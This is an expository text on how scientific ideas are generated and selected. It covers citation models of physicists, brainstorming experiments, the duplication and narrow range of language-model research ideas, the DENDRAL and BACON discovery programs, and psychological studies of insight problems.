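But the tickets are not equally good for everyone. Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which all physicists draw their papers' citations from one common distribution and differ only in how many papers they write. It failed in two ways. It did not reproduce how the citations of the best paper rise with the number of papers. It also could not explain why physicists whose other papers did well had better best papers. They therefore gave each scientist a personal factor, Q:

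citations of a paper = Q × p

Here p (unrelated to Simonton's p) is the luck of the project, drawn for each paper from a distribution shared by all scientists. Q is estimated from the average of the logarithms of a scientist's citations, so a single famous paper hardly affects it. Q is also stable over a career. For 95 per cent of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, it differed between the first and second halves of their careers by no more than expected from chance.

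Luck accounts for about 82 per cent of the variation between papers on a logarithmic scale, and Q for the other 18 per cent, based on the fitted variances (0.93 for the logarithm of p and 0.21 for that of Q). Over a career, however, luck varies from paper to paper, while the same Q multiplies the luck of every paper. A physicist with a Q of 1.2 must write at least 100 papers for the best to reach about 30 citations. With the same number of papers and a Q of 10, the best should reach about 250. Doubling the output adds seven citations to the best paper when Q is 1.2 and more than 50 when Q is 10.

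Doubling their output gives both physicists about the same proportional gain, between a fifth and a quarter. Each additional paper adds less than the one before, as is usual with repeated draws. But because of the difference in Q, one physicist starts at eight times the other's level. If the fitted distribution held far beyond any real career, the physicist with the low Q would need roughly 450,000 papers to expect a best paper as good as the other's.

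Sinatra and colleagues' model treats Q as skill at carrying out projects and p as luck in choosing them, but the data cannot separate the two. A physicist who consistently chose better projects would have more citations on every paper, and therefore a high Q. So Q may include a good deal of research taste, and perhaps also the advantages of a good education or a famous institution. The researchers say that its origin is unknown. Physicists with a high Q also publish somewhat more (the correlation between the logarithms of Q and the number of papers is about 0.34). Part of any link between output and success across scientists is therefore due to Q, and someone who simply wrote more papers would gain less than that link suggests.

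Q was the best of the measures tested for identifying Nobel laureates, and the number of papers was the worst. The sample includes only people who stayed in physics for decades, and citations measure attention, which is only loosely related to truth.

### Brainstorming alone and in groups

Experiments on brainstorming come closer to measuring ideas before they are filtered. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised the method in the 1950s, told groups to hold back criticism and produce as many ideas as they could, because quantity would lead to quality. He was largely right about this. People and groups who produce more ideas generally produce more good ones, while the average quality changes little. Simonton cites work by Jung and others in which the quality of people's ideas correlated highly with their number. These findings don't show whether people can then pick out the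 good ideas.

Osborn was wrong to think that people have more ideas in a group than alone. Experimenters test this by comparing groups that talk together with *nominal groups*, in which the same number of people work separately. The experimenters pool the separate lists and count each repeated idea once. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) reviewed 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the four exceptions all used groups of two.

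The two psychologists then tested three explanations. Members of a group might make less effort because others will do the work, they might fear what the others think, or they might lose ideas while waiting to speak. The first two had only modest effects. To test the third, they put people in separate rooms with lights that showed when another member was talking. People who had to wait until nobody else was talking produced at most about half as many ideas as people working alone. People who had the same lights but could ignore them produced about as many as those working alone. So taking turns was enough to cause the loss, even without discussion or social pressure. While people wait, they may forget an idea, decide that it isn't worth mentioning, or rehearse it instead of thinking of the next.

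The size of the loss is consistent with the lead that hybrid groups had over teams in the experiment by Girotra and colleagues. It also suggests that groups could easily reduce the loss by letting people write down their ideas separately before they meet.

Conversation may still be useful in research. Brainstorming tasks are short, need little specialised knowledge and rarely require people to correct one another's mistakes. A scientist who hears why an idea cannot work may save a year, and a count of ideas per half hour would not measure that benefit.

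### How many of a language model's ideas are distinct

Copies of a language model can all write at the same time, so none has to wait its turn, but they repeat one another. In an early measurement of this, reported in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short research ideas on a single topic in language processing. A program converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers counted two ideas as duplicates if the similarity of their lists exceeded 0.8. Only about 200 distinct ideas remained, or 5 per cent. New ideas became rarer as the run went on, so doubling its length would have added far fewer than 200 more.

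Calculations about volume should use the 200 distinct ideas, not the 4,000 raw ones, because a duplicate succeeds or fails together with the original. Suppose again that each idea has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right and that a cheap test can show whether it is. The chance that at least one is right is 98 per cent with 4,000 independent ideas but only 18 per cent with 200, however many times the model has reworded them. At the average rate of 1 distinct idea in 20, producing the 3,000 needed for a 95 per cent chance would take 60,000 raw ideas, and in practice many more, since the rate keeps falling. It may be impossible if the model can produce fewer than 3,000 distinct ideas on the topic.

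Two ideas should count as distinct if they could give different results when tested. Two programs that differ in one line, or two molecules that differ in one atom, can look nearly identical as text, yet one may work and the other fail. Discarding one as a duplicate would then be a mistake. Two research proposals that differ only in terminology, however, are the same idea. A fixed similarity threshold such as 0.8 cannot tell these cases apart, so the figure of 200 is approximate.

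Bisht and colleagues found that using models from different companies reduced the repetition only slightly. They gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI the full text of 102 papers, about half on materials science and half on biology, and had each model write ten new hypotheses to extend each paper. For the materials papers, the average similarity was 0.64 between hypotheses from different companies' models and 0.72 between repeated answers from one model. For the biology papers, the averages were 0.69 and 0.76.

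They also calculated the Vendi score, which measures the effective number of distinct hypotheses. It is 1 if all ten are identical and 10 if they have nothing in common.

| Source of the ten hypotheses | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Ten different models | 3.6 | 3.1 |

Going from one model to ten therefore raises the scores by about a fifth to a quarter. As a rough illustration, suppose these scores were counts of independent hypotheses, each with a 10 per cent chance of being right. For the materials papers, using ten models instead of one would then raise the chance of at least one being right from 26 to 32 per cent, whereas ten independent hypotheses would give 65 per cent.

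Bisht and colleagues attribute the convergence partly to preference optimisation, the stage of training that adjusts a model towards answers people rate highly. Earlier research found that this stage reduces the variety of a model's output. The experiment is consistent with that explanation but doesn't test it, because it didn't compare the same models before and after that stage. Companies also train their models on much the same scientific literature, which could produce similar hypotheses without preference optimisation. The experiment didn't give people the same task either, and ten scientists who read one paper and suggest how to extend it might also repeat one another a good deal.

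### The spread of human and model ideas

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared ideas from people and language models. They extracted the central idea from 11,683 papers published at machine-learning conferences and in the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that probably led to it, gave their titles and abstracts to nine language models, and had each model propose a new idea. Another model then sorted all the ideas by the kind of gap they addressed and the kind of method they used, with seven categories for each. Its classifications agreed well with those of two of the researchers on a sample of 150 papers.

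The models strongly tended to describe the gap as two bodies of work that nobody had joined, and to propose a method that combined them. People more often replaced one faulty component or separated two mechanisms that others had confused. The last two rows of the table show the researchers' measure of spread (normalised entropy) as an effective number of categories, which would be 7 if a source used all seven equally often.

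| | Human ideas | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is a missing connection | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| The method is a synthesis | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Effective number of kinds of gap | 6.1 | 2.9–4.4 |
| Effective number of kinds of method | 6.0 | 4.1–5.5 |

More reasoning made the models' ideas narrower. When Chen and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of a small model, Qwen3-8B, the share of its ideas that were about missing connections rose from 50 to 71 per cent. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash it rose from 52 to 59 per cent. Replacing abstracts with summaries of the full papers did not make the models' ideas more like people's, and neither did rewording the prompt.

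The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The human ideas come from thousands of research groups, each with its own training, equipment and past failures, while each set of model ideas comes from one model with one set of instructions. A single human group that had to write 11,683 proposals would no doubt repeat itself too. The task may also encourage synthesis, because anyone given half a dozen related abstracts and asked to find gaps across them is likely to look for connections. Most of the nine models were also smaller or older than the strongest ones available by the end of 2026.

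The unfair comparison is still the relevant one for someone who wants to replace a research community with many copies of one model. Much of the variety in a community's ideas comes from differences between its members, which copies don't have. Adding copies produces more ideas, but it produces more distinct ideas only if something makes the copies differ, such as different data, experimental results or descriptions of the problem.

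Ideas can be good even when their range is narrow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly better than the human papers on naming a precise obstacle and avoiding generic phrasing, but its ideas were concentrated in fewer categories. If a field's best opportunities lie in missing connections, a generator that concentrates on those will do better than one that spreads its ideas evenly.

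## Building the selection into the generator: DENDRAL and BACON

A narrow generator works well if it concentrates on the part of the search space that contains the answer. Two early programs, DENDRAL and BACON, used deliberately narrow generators. DENDRAL, which a group at Stanford University started in 1965, worked out the structures of molecules. BACON, which Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed from the late 1970s, found equations in tables of numbers. Both programs avoided generating most of the possible bad candidates, so no later step had to discard them.

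### Working out a molecule from its fragments

Chemists often know which atoms a compound contains before they know how the atoms are connected. To find out, they can use a mass spectrometer, which breaks the molecules by bombarding them with electrons and records the mass and abundance of each kind of charged fragment. They then have to infer which structure would break that way.

In their retrospective *DENDRAL*, project members Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) recall how the work began. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg wanted to identify compounds that a NASA probe might find on Mars, and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum was looking for a scientific task for studying how people form hypotheses.

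The number of possible structures grows quickly with the size of the molecule. *On Generality and Problem Solving* (Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, 1971) gives 75 possible structures without rings for ten carbon atoms and their hydrogens, and 989 when one oxygen atom is added.

DENDRAL was based on Lederberg's algorithm for listing every possible structure exactly once. One molecule can be written down in many ways, depending on where the description starts, so the algorithm always starts from the molecule's centre, the atom or bond that divides it most evenly. It then puts the branches in a fixed order, first by number of atoms, then by kind of atom, and so on. This gives each structure a single standard name. The program begins with the lowest name and rearranges the atoms step by step until it reaches the highest.

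So DENDRAL's generator produced no near-duplicates, unlike the language model that wrote 4,000 ideas, only 200 of them distinct. It also could not miss the right answer as Bragg's group did, unless someone gave it a constraint that excluded that answer. But the only chemistry it used was the number of bonds each kind of atom can form, and most of the structures it could list were useless.

### Plan, generate, test

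The designers dealt with this by adding a planning stage before the generator and a testing stage after it. Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969), in *HEURISTIC DENDRAL*, show all three stages on 3-octanone, a ketone with eight carbon atoms, sixteen hydrogens and one oxygen. It is called a ketone because a carbon inside its chain has a double bond to the oxygen.

1. Plan. The planner looked for patterns of peaks that indicate particular groups of atoms. A ketone tends to break on either side of its carbon–oxygen group, which has a mass of 28, and either fragment can keep the group. The masses of the two fragments therefore add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28. Here the molecule has a mass of 128, and the spectrum has peaks at 57 and 99, which add up to 156. Other peaks indicated that the group on one side was an ethyl group, with two carbons. The planner put this kind of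 ketone on a list of required fragments and ten other groups on a list of forbidden ones.
2. Generate. The generator treated the required fragment as if it were a single large atom. The fragment contained six of the eight carbons, so there were only two left to place, and only three ways to place them. Without the plan, the generator would have produced 698 chemically stable structures.
3. Test. Another part of the program predicted the spectrum of each of the three structures and compared it with the real one.

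The test ranked a wrong structure first because the real spectrum has a peak at 72, which the program's theory predicted for that structure but not for 3-octanone. In another run, on 4-octanone, the planner left two structures, and the test correctly rejected the wrong one because that structure should have produced a peak at 100 and the spectrum had none. In both runs the planner had already excluded more than 99 per cent of the structures, so a mistake by the test could do little harm, because a chemist can easily check two or three structures by other means.

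### How far the numbers fell

Feigenbaum and colleagues published counts for dozens of compounds. The third column of the table shows the counts after applying general rules about which structures are too unstable to exist. These rules excluded many amino acids but no ethers or amines. The fourth column adds the mass spectrum, and the last adds nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data, which the program used to count methyl groups (a carbon with three hydrogens).

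| Compound | Possible structures | Chemically stable | Left after using the mass spectrum | Left after adding NMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threonine (amino acid) | 1,758 | 238 | 2 | not used |
| Leucine (amino acid) | about 10,000 | 3,275 | 288 | not used |
| Di-n-decyl ether | 11,428,365 | 11,428,365 | 22,366 | 1 |
| Bis-2-ethylhexyl amine | 321,988 | 321,988 | 2,340 | 24 |
| N,N-dimethyl-n-octadecyl amine | 14,715,813 | 14,715,813 | 1,284,792 | 1 |

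For the last compound, the mass spectrum halved the number of possibilities about 3.5 times, and the count of methyl groups halved it another 20 times. The count was so informative because every branch in a carbon chain adds an end, which is normally a methyl group. This molecule has three chains attached to a nitrogen atom and only three methyl groups, so none of the chains can branch. Bis-2-ethylhexyl amine does have branched chains, and the program could not tell exactly where the branches were, which left 24 structures.

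Feigenbaum and colleagues remark that human experts with only the mass spectrum of an amine were no better off than the program, and perhaps worse off. Chemists therefore needed a second measurement to solve these problems, because more candidates or better judgement would not have been enough.

With leucine, the constraints on the generator were weaker, so more of the selection was left to the test. It excluded 277 of the 288 structures, and the right one tied for second place among the remaining 11. In their work on the amines, Buchs and colleagues put all the theory of mass spectrometry into the planning stage. That left no selection for the testing stage, and they did not use it.

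### Why an early constraint saves work

A constraint excludes the same structures whether the program applies it before or after generating them, but applying it before takes much less work. Suppose building a structure takes ten steps, with three options at each step, one of which breaks a rule. A program that checks the rule only at the end builds 3¹⁰ = 59,049 structures and discards all but 2¹⁰ = 1,024, while one that checks at each step builds only those 1,024. The saving grows with the size of the problem, because rejecting a bad piece early rules out every structure that would have contained it.

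In an example from Buchanan and colleagues, the program has to divide six carbons and six oxygens between two halves of a molecule. It first tries putting all the carbons in one half and all the oxygens in the other. It can build 17 different carbon halves, but the stability rules allow no half made of six oxygens, so all 17 are wasted. If the program checks both halves before building either, it can skip this division.

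The test was also slow. Feigenbaum and colleagues write that in the general version of DENDRAL, "the generator is too prolific and the test is too expensive." They estimated that specialised planning rules made the program up to 30,000 times faster. Amine problems took about half a second each on average, while ketones and ethers, for which the planning was less thorough, took a few minutes.

Much of the planner's knowledge was also in the test. The test used a theory of how molecules break to predict a structure's spectrum. The planner needed rules for working backward, from peaks to pieces of structure. The team first got these rules by questioning chemists at length. Later it wrote a program that derived them from the theory for several families of compounds. The theory then had to be applied only once to each family, when the program wrote the rules, instead of to every candidate.

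### What cannot be moved, and what can go wrong

The DENDRAL team tried a shortcut, running the full test on partly built structures, but it failed, partly because the test was too slow to run so often. The theory was also most informative about the ends of a molecule, while the generator started at the centre and reached the ends last. Feigenbaum and colleagues saw this as a mismatch between two representations that they could fix only by rewriting much of the program.

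Lindsay and colleagues give two general reasons why some testing has to stay at the end: some tests make sense only for a complete candidate, and others are practical only when few candidates remain. They also tried to improve a candidate gradually by comparing its predicted spectrum with the real one. This failed because a small change in a molecule's structure can change its spectrum completely, so the comparison didn't show when a candidate was nearly right.

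An early constraint is also more dangerous if it is wrong. A chemist may notice a correct structure that fails the test, because it still appears in the output, but can't notice one that the generator never builds. An earlier version of the program excluded the correct structures for two ketones in this way. The team knew the right answers and could correct the rules, but a chemist with an unknown compound would have had no warning. Because DENDRAL's constraints were written down, anyone who doubted one could remove it and run the program again. That is hard to do with a constraint that a scientist has absorbed through training.

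Few chemists used the programs, although a company sold a version of one. Lindsay and colleagues suggest that the useful range was narrow. If the program left only a few structures, the chemist could probably have solved the problem alone, and if it left a thousand, the problem was still unsolved. The team also ran the program on the constraints reported in about a dozen published papers. It often found other structures that fitted them, but the chemist's answer was right in every case except one, where the chemist agreed that a few of the alternatives were possible and had been overlooked. This was an informal check of finished work, so it is weak evidence about problems that chemists gave up on. But for these papers a complete list of candidates would rarely have changed the conclusion, presumably because the chemists had used knowledge that they did not report.

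### BACON and the planets

In 1619, the astronomer Johannes Kepler published what became known as his third law: the square of a planet's period (the time it takes to go round the sun) is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun. BACON could find this law from a table of distances and periods using three rules:

- If a term has the same value in every row, state that as a law.
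- If two terms rise together, form their ratio.
- If one term rises as the other falls, form their product.

The table shows the steps with modern figures. Distance D is in units of the earth's distance from the sun, and period P is in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
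| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.457 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program forms their ratio, D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these two terms and gets D³/P². This third new term is constant, so the program has found the law.

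BACON's rules made this search only about three times as fast as trying terms in random order. There are just 16 products of powers of D and P with whole-number exponents from −3 to 3, counting terms that are powers of one another once. A program trying them in random order would need between eight and nine attempts on average. The rules would matter much more with five variables, where there are over 8,000 such terms. With two, most of the selection came from the decision to look at just these two columns and to combine them only by multiplying and dividing.

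The program also needs a tolerance, because real measurements are never exactly constant. With data for only Venus and the earth, and a tolerance of 10 per cent either side of the average, it would stop at D/P and output the law that distance is proportional to period. A stricter tolerance or more planets would prevent this mistake, but too strict a tolerance would reject the true law whenever the data were noisy.

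### Students with Kepler's numbers

In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1990) gave the same problem to 14 people. The subjects received the distances and periods of the planets as two columns of numbers, without being told what the numbers represented, and had to find a law that summarised them. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close.

The researchers recorded the subjects as they worked. The subjects searched mainly by trying one type of formula after another, using methods similar to BACON's, and the successful ones showed no creative process beyond ordinary problem solving. All 14 had the same data, so the difference in their results must have come from how they searched and how much mathematics they knew. Fourteen people are too few to estimate how common success would be, but the four who succeeded show that this step does not require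 someone with Kepler's ability.

### The objection that people had done the hard part

Critics of BACON objected that its designers had already done most of the work of discovery by picking two relevant variables out of everything one could record about a planet and supplying tidy values for both. Even the choice of distance depends on a theory, because measuring distance from the sun makes sense only if the planets go round the sun. Their distances from the earth change all the time, and none of BACON's simple rules would connect those distances with the periods. Kepler had been looking for a link between distances and periods since the 1590s, and it is hard to explain why he needed so long if finding it takes three steps.

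Simon, Langley and their colleagues replied that they had given BACON the same sort of data that the historical scientists had. Kepler had inherited the idea of distance from the sun from Copernicus, and many of his observations from Tycho Brahe. They thought that discovery consists of many small abilities, none of them mysterious, and that BACON modeled one of these and other programs could supply the rest. Langley worked on later systems with abilities that BACON lacked, and one successor, FAHRENHEIT, collected its own data by controlling chemistry experiments, well before the robot scientists.

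They also showed that such a program could use theory. Bradshaw, Langley and Simon, in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, discuss Black's law, which gives the final temperature when two liquids are mixed. One version of the program looked for formulas that treat both liquids alike, since it doesn't matter which is called the first. Another approach assumed that something is conserved and distinguished quantities that add up when the liquids are combined, such as mass, from those that don't, such as temperature. If 1 kilogram of water at 20 degrees is mixed with 3 kilograms at 60, the masses add up to 4 kilograms, but the final temperature is 50 degrees, not 80. A program that starts from conservation has far fewer formulas to consider.

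These replies are convincing about the step from a table to a law, but they don't show that this step was the difficult one. Qin and Simon's result suggests it wasn't. If about a third of a group of students can find the law once they have the right two columns, Kepler probably had most of his difficulty getting to those columns and giving up other ideas about what determines the planets' distances.

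### Stored pruning

DENDRAL also shows why the number of candidates and the quality of pruning are hard to measure separately. With threonine, the generator produced 2 structures out of 1,758. If the designers had put all the constraints in the test instead, the generator would have produced all 1,758 and the test would have rejected 1,756. Both programs would use the same knowledge and give the same answer, but an observer who counted candidates would conclude that the first generates few candidates and needs almost no pruning, while the second generates many and prunes them very well.

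A good generator therefore contains knowledge, acquired earlier, that keeps it from producing many bad candidates. Chemists and programmers spent thousands of hours building this knowledge into DENDRAL. People seem to acquire it through practice. Lindsay and colleagues cite an estimate that a chess expert knows 10,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, and such a player presumably never thinks of most of the bad moves that a beginner has to consider and reject. Training a language model on a critic's scores similarly makes the model less likely to write what the critic would reject.

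In the experiment proposed earlier, the generator stays the same and only the judge changes. If a better judge makes little difference, judgement may still have been essential, because the generator may already contain most of it. For the amines, replacing DENDRAL's test with a coin toss would have changed almost nothing, but without the chemical knowledge in its generator the program would have faced millions of structures. To find out how much that knowledge contributes, an experimenter also has to remove it from the generator. This is possible when the knowledge is a list of written rules, but much harder when it is spread through a person's memory or a model's weights.

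## Insight as a change in how the problem is represented

Bragg's group was stuck because the answer lay outside its search space. Psychologists have studied the same predicament with small puzzles. People try the obvious approaches, reach an *impasse* where they don't know what to do next, and then sometimes see the answer all at once. Psychologists call this *insight*, and many explain it as a change in how the person represents the problem. If they are right, discovery can stall for a reason that neither generating more candidates nor pruning them better will fix.

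### The mutilated checkerboard

An 8 × 8 checkerboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off has 62 squares. A domino covers two adjacent squares. Can 31 dominoes cover the board exactly?

Most people begin by laying dominoes. They may get 30 down, find that the last two squares are apart, move a few dominoes and try again. There are 12,988,816 ways to cover an intact board, so it seems reasonable to expect that some arrangement will fit this one. But none does, as three steps show:

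1. Neighbouring squares on a checkerboard always differ in colour, so every domino covers one black square and one white one.
2. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour. If both are white, removing them leaves 32 black squares and 30 white ones.
3. Thirty-one dominoes would cover 31 squares of each colour, so they cannot cover this board.

The argument also explains why the attempts failed. Thirty dominoes cover all the white squares, so the two squares left are both black and can never be adjacent.

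The mathematician Shmuel Winograd showed this without using colour, by counting the dominoes that stand upright. The top row has seven squares, and dominoes lying flat cover an even number of them, so an odd number of upright dominoes must reach down into the second row. That leaves an odd number of squares in the second row, so an odd number of dominoes reach into the third, and so on. An odd number of dominoes cross each of the seven boundaries between rows, so the number of upright dominoes is odd. The same reasoning applied to columns shows that the number of flat ones is odd too. The total must therefore be even, but covering the board takes 31 dominoes, which is an odd number.

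Exhaustive search can also settle the puzzle. Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, in *In Search of Insight* (1990), report a program that proved the covering impossible after 758,148 domino placements. At one placement a second, a person would need almost nine days without a break. Larger boards require far more search, while the colour argument stays the same length. An intact 12 × 12 board, for example, has about 53 million billion coverings. So a person could in principle reach the answer using the original representation, but it would take far too much work.

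In 1964, the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the puzzle as a challenge for theorem-proving programs. If the programmer describes the board square by square in elementary logic, a standard proof method called resolution needs exponentially more steps as the board grows. In *The Mutilated Checkerboard in Set Theory* (2001), McCarthy gave a short description and proof in the language of sets and argued that any serious set-theory program should accept both. Several proof assistants can check the colour argument, but checking it is much easier than thinking of using colour.

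### Getting people to notice colour

Kaplan and Simon gave each of four groups a different version of the board. The squares were blank on the first, coloured alternately black and pink on the second, labelled "black" and "pink" on the third, and labelled "bread" and "butter" on the fourth. The experimenters gave hints to people who were stuck. People with the bread-and-butter board solved the puzzle about twice as fast as those with the blank board, and needed one hint on average instead of about three. The other two groups came in between.

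All four versions had the same geometry. Real colours helped less than the words "bread" and "butter", presumably because people expect a checkerboard to have colours and take them for decoration. The words are unexpected, so people wonder why they are there, and they also suggest a pair. Effort was a poor substitute for noticing the right feature. One graduate student in chemical engineering worked on the puzzle for 18 hours and filled 61 notebook pages without solving it.

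Kaplan and Simon concluded that insight is also a kind of search, but among representations of the problem instead of domino placements. People who succeeded tended to look for what stayed the same from one failure to the next, such as the colour of the two squares left uncovered. Psychologists had explained many other kinds of problem solving as search but had made little progress with insight, and *What makes an insight problem?* treats Kaplan and Simon's work as an exception.

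If Kaplan and Simon are right, the third answer is partly generate-and-test again, with representations as the candidates. A solver could describe the board by position, by row, by the edges around its boundary or by colour, and must choose which description to pursue. Searching for a representation still differs in practice from searching for a layout, because laying ten times as many dominoes does not lead a solver to consider ten times as many descriptions. But the failed layouts are useful if someone looks for what they have in common.

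What a person already knows affects which descriptions of a problem come to mind. *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019) reports that chess experts solved the checkerboard puzzle more often than novices, but had a weaker "Aha!" experience. Chess players have good reason to attend to the colour of squares, since a bishop never leaves the colour it starts on, so the useful representation was already familiar to them.

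### Matchsticks and unnecessary rules

The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson proposed that people first represent a problem based on past experience, and that this representation determines which solutions they consider. If none of those solutions works, they reach an impasse. In *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999) specified two ways out. A person can relax a constraint, by giving up an assumption about what counts as a solution, or decompose a chunk, by seeing a familiar pattern as separate parts.

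They tested this by asking people to correct false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks by moving one stick. School arithmetic makes this harder because it teaches that one cannot simply change a number, let alone a plus sign. The researchers predicted that the more of the equation an assumption affected, the harder people would find it to give up. They also predicted that people would take apart VII more easily than X, because the parts of VII are themselves numerals, while the two slanted sticks of X mean nothing separately.

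Twenty students in Hamburg had up to five minutes for each puzzle, then did a second set of puzzles of the same types. The researchers recorded 300 seconds for each unsolved puzzle.

| Example | Solution | What the solver must accept | Median time, first set | Median time, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | Numbers can change | 40 s | 33 s |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | The plus sign can change too | 155 s | 38 s |
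| III = III + III | III = III = III | An equation need not calculate anything | 300 s | 10 s |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | X is two sticks | 140 s | 42 s |

At least half the students failed on the third type of puzzle the first time, but the second time it had the shortest median time. The order of difficulty was the same for another 38 people, who did one set of new puzzles, with median times of 43, 126, 300 and 104 seconds.

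The number of possible moves can hardly have stopped the students. The puzzle III = III + III has only 13 sticks, and anyone who tried each one in every sensible position would soon turn the upright stick of the plus sign. The students evidently left that move out of their search.

The improvement on the second set is weaker evidence of a change in representation than it seems. Knoblich and colleagues told students the solution whenever time ran out, so many of those who solved the second puzzle of the third type had just learned the trick from the experimenter. They may have changed how they represented the problem or simply remembered what to do. Either way, one person's discovery became easy for others once someone explained it, which also happens in science.

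### Nine dots and the appearance of progress

James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle explained impasses without any special process of insight. Their main example was the nine-dot problem, in which people must connect a 3 × 3 square of dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen. Usually, fewer than 5 per cent solve it. The traditional explanation for their failure is that people assume the lines must stay inside the square.

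*Information Processing and Insight* (2001) proposed that people do two ordinary things: they choose the line that crosses off the most dots, and they check their progress by comparing the number of dots each line crosses off with the average that the remaining lines must cross off. They look for a different kind of move only when their progress falls short.

In the nine-dot problem, a first line along the top row crosses off three dots. Six remain for the other three lines, so each must cross off two. A line down the right-hand column and another along the bottom row each do this. But the last two dots are the centre and the middle of the left side, and no single straight line from the bottom-left corner passes through both.

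A correct solution starts along the top row and continues one space beyond it. The second line runs diagonally back through the middle dots of the right-hand column and the bottom row, ending one space below the left-hand column. The third goes up that column, and the fourth runs diagonally from the top-left dot to the bottom-right one. These lines cross off 3, 2, 2 and 2 new dots, compared with 3, 2, 2 and 1 for the failed attempt. The counts differ only on the fourth line, so a person who judges progress by counting dots has no reason to prefer the correct solution before then.

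This account predicts that if the experimenter draws the first line, a diagonal that stays inside the square should help more than a line that extends outside it, because the diagonal leads to trouble sooner. After the diagonal, the second line can cover two new dots, but the third can cover only one if it too stays inside, so the shortfall appears one line earlier. If the difficulty were the assumption about staying inside the square, the line that extends outside should help more. MacGregor and colleagues found that more people solved the problem when the first line stayed inside.

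### What each theory gets right

Other experiments supported progress monitoring. Ormerod, Chronicle and MacGregor gave people eight coins and asked them to move two so that every coin touched exactly three others, which requires stacking. When the starting arrangement offered moves that seemed to make progress without stacking, fewer people succeeded and hints about the correct first move were less useful. Ormerod and colleagues argued that a full explanation needs both the mistaken constraints and the process that steers people towards them.

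Two other comparisons favoured representational change. Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich made matchstick puzzles that needed two moves, varying both how much the representation had to change and how useful ordinary rules of thumb were. The amount of representational change strongly affected how many people succeeded, while the usefulness of the rules of thumb had hardly any effect. *Testing Two Cognitive Theories of Insight* recorded eye movements during a puzzle that neither side had used before. The results gave some support to both theories, but representational change predicted performance better.

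Each theory did best on the kind of puzzle its proponents had chosen. A matchstick equation is either true or false after a move, so solvers have little sense of getting closer, whereas many moves in the dot and coin puzzles seem like progress but aren't. Progress monitoring explains when people give up an approach, while representational change explains what they must give up to solve the puzzle.

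A better representation does not always lead to a solution. Chronicle, Ormerod and MacGregor (2001), in *When insight just won't come*, showed people visual hints to the nine-dot solution, and the hints largely failed. Once lines may end anywhere on the page, there are far more lines to consider.

Katona's five-square problem has the same difficulty. The solver must turn five squares made of 16 sticks into four squares by moving three sticks. Four squares have 16 sides, so no two squares can share a stick. But even someone who sees this must choose which three sticks to move from 560 possible combinations. *Insight and Search in Katona’s Five-Square Problem*, an experiment with 168 people, found that search and representational change interact, and that the search remaining after the change can be a major obstacle.

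So changing the representation and having more candidates can each be useless without the other. A judge who rewards visible progress may also prolong an impasse by approving step after step in an approach that cannot work.

### Can people trust the feeling of insight?

If people could sense that they were getting close to an insight, they could use the feeling to decide which approach to continue. In 1987, Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe tested whether people can sense this. According to *Applying Gestalt Psychology to Problem-Solving* (Graham and Griffin, 2025), participants had four minutes for each problem and rated every 15 seconds how "warm" they were, meaning how close to a solution. The ratings often rose gradually on ordinary problems, but on insight problems they often stayed low until just before the solution. An earlier Metcalfe study, *Premonitions of Insight Predict Impending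 Error* (1986), found that when warmth did rise gradually on insight problems, the answer that followed was more likely to be wrong.

The feeling that comes with a finished answer is more informative. Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016), in *Insight Solutions Are Correct More Often Than Analytic Solutions*, asked people whether each answer had come suddenly or step by step. About 94 per cent of the sudden answers to one type of word puzzle were correct, compared with 78 per cent of the step-by-step answers. For one type of picture puzzle, the figures were 78 and 63 per cent. Strickland, Wiley and Ohlsson (2022), in *Hints and the Aha-Accuracy Effect in Insight Problem Solving*, call this the Aha-accuracy effect.

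Part of the gap may come from the time limits. When time is running out, a person working step by step can offer a half-finished answer, while someone waiting for an insight has nothing to offer and leaves a blank, which does not count as a wrong answer.

Experimenters can also produce the feeling artificially. Laukkonen and colleagues (2020), in *The Dark Side of Eureka*, showed people factual claims with one word scrambled. Those who had an "Aha!" moment when they unscrambled the word were more inclined to believe the claim, although solving an anagram is no evidence that the claim is true. Ormerod and Ross, in *Process or Phenomenology*, warn against the related mistake of inferring from the feeling that a special mental process produced the idea.

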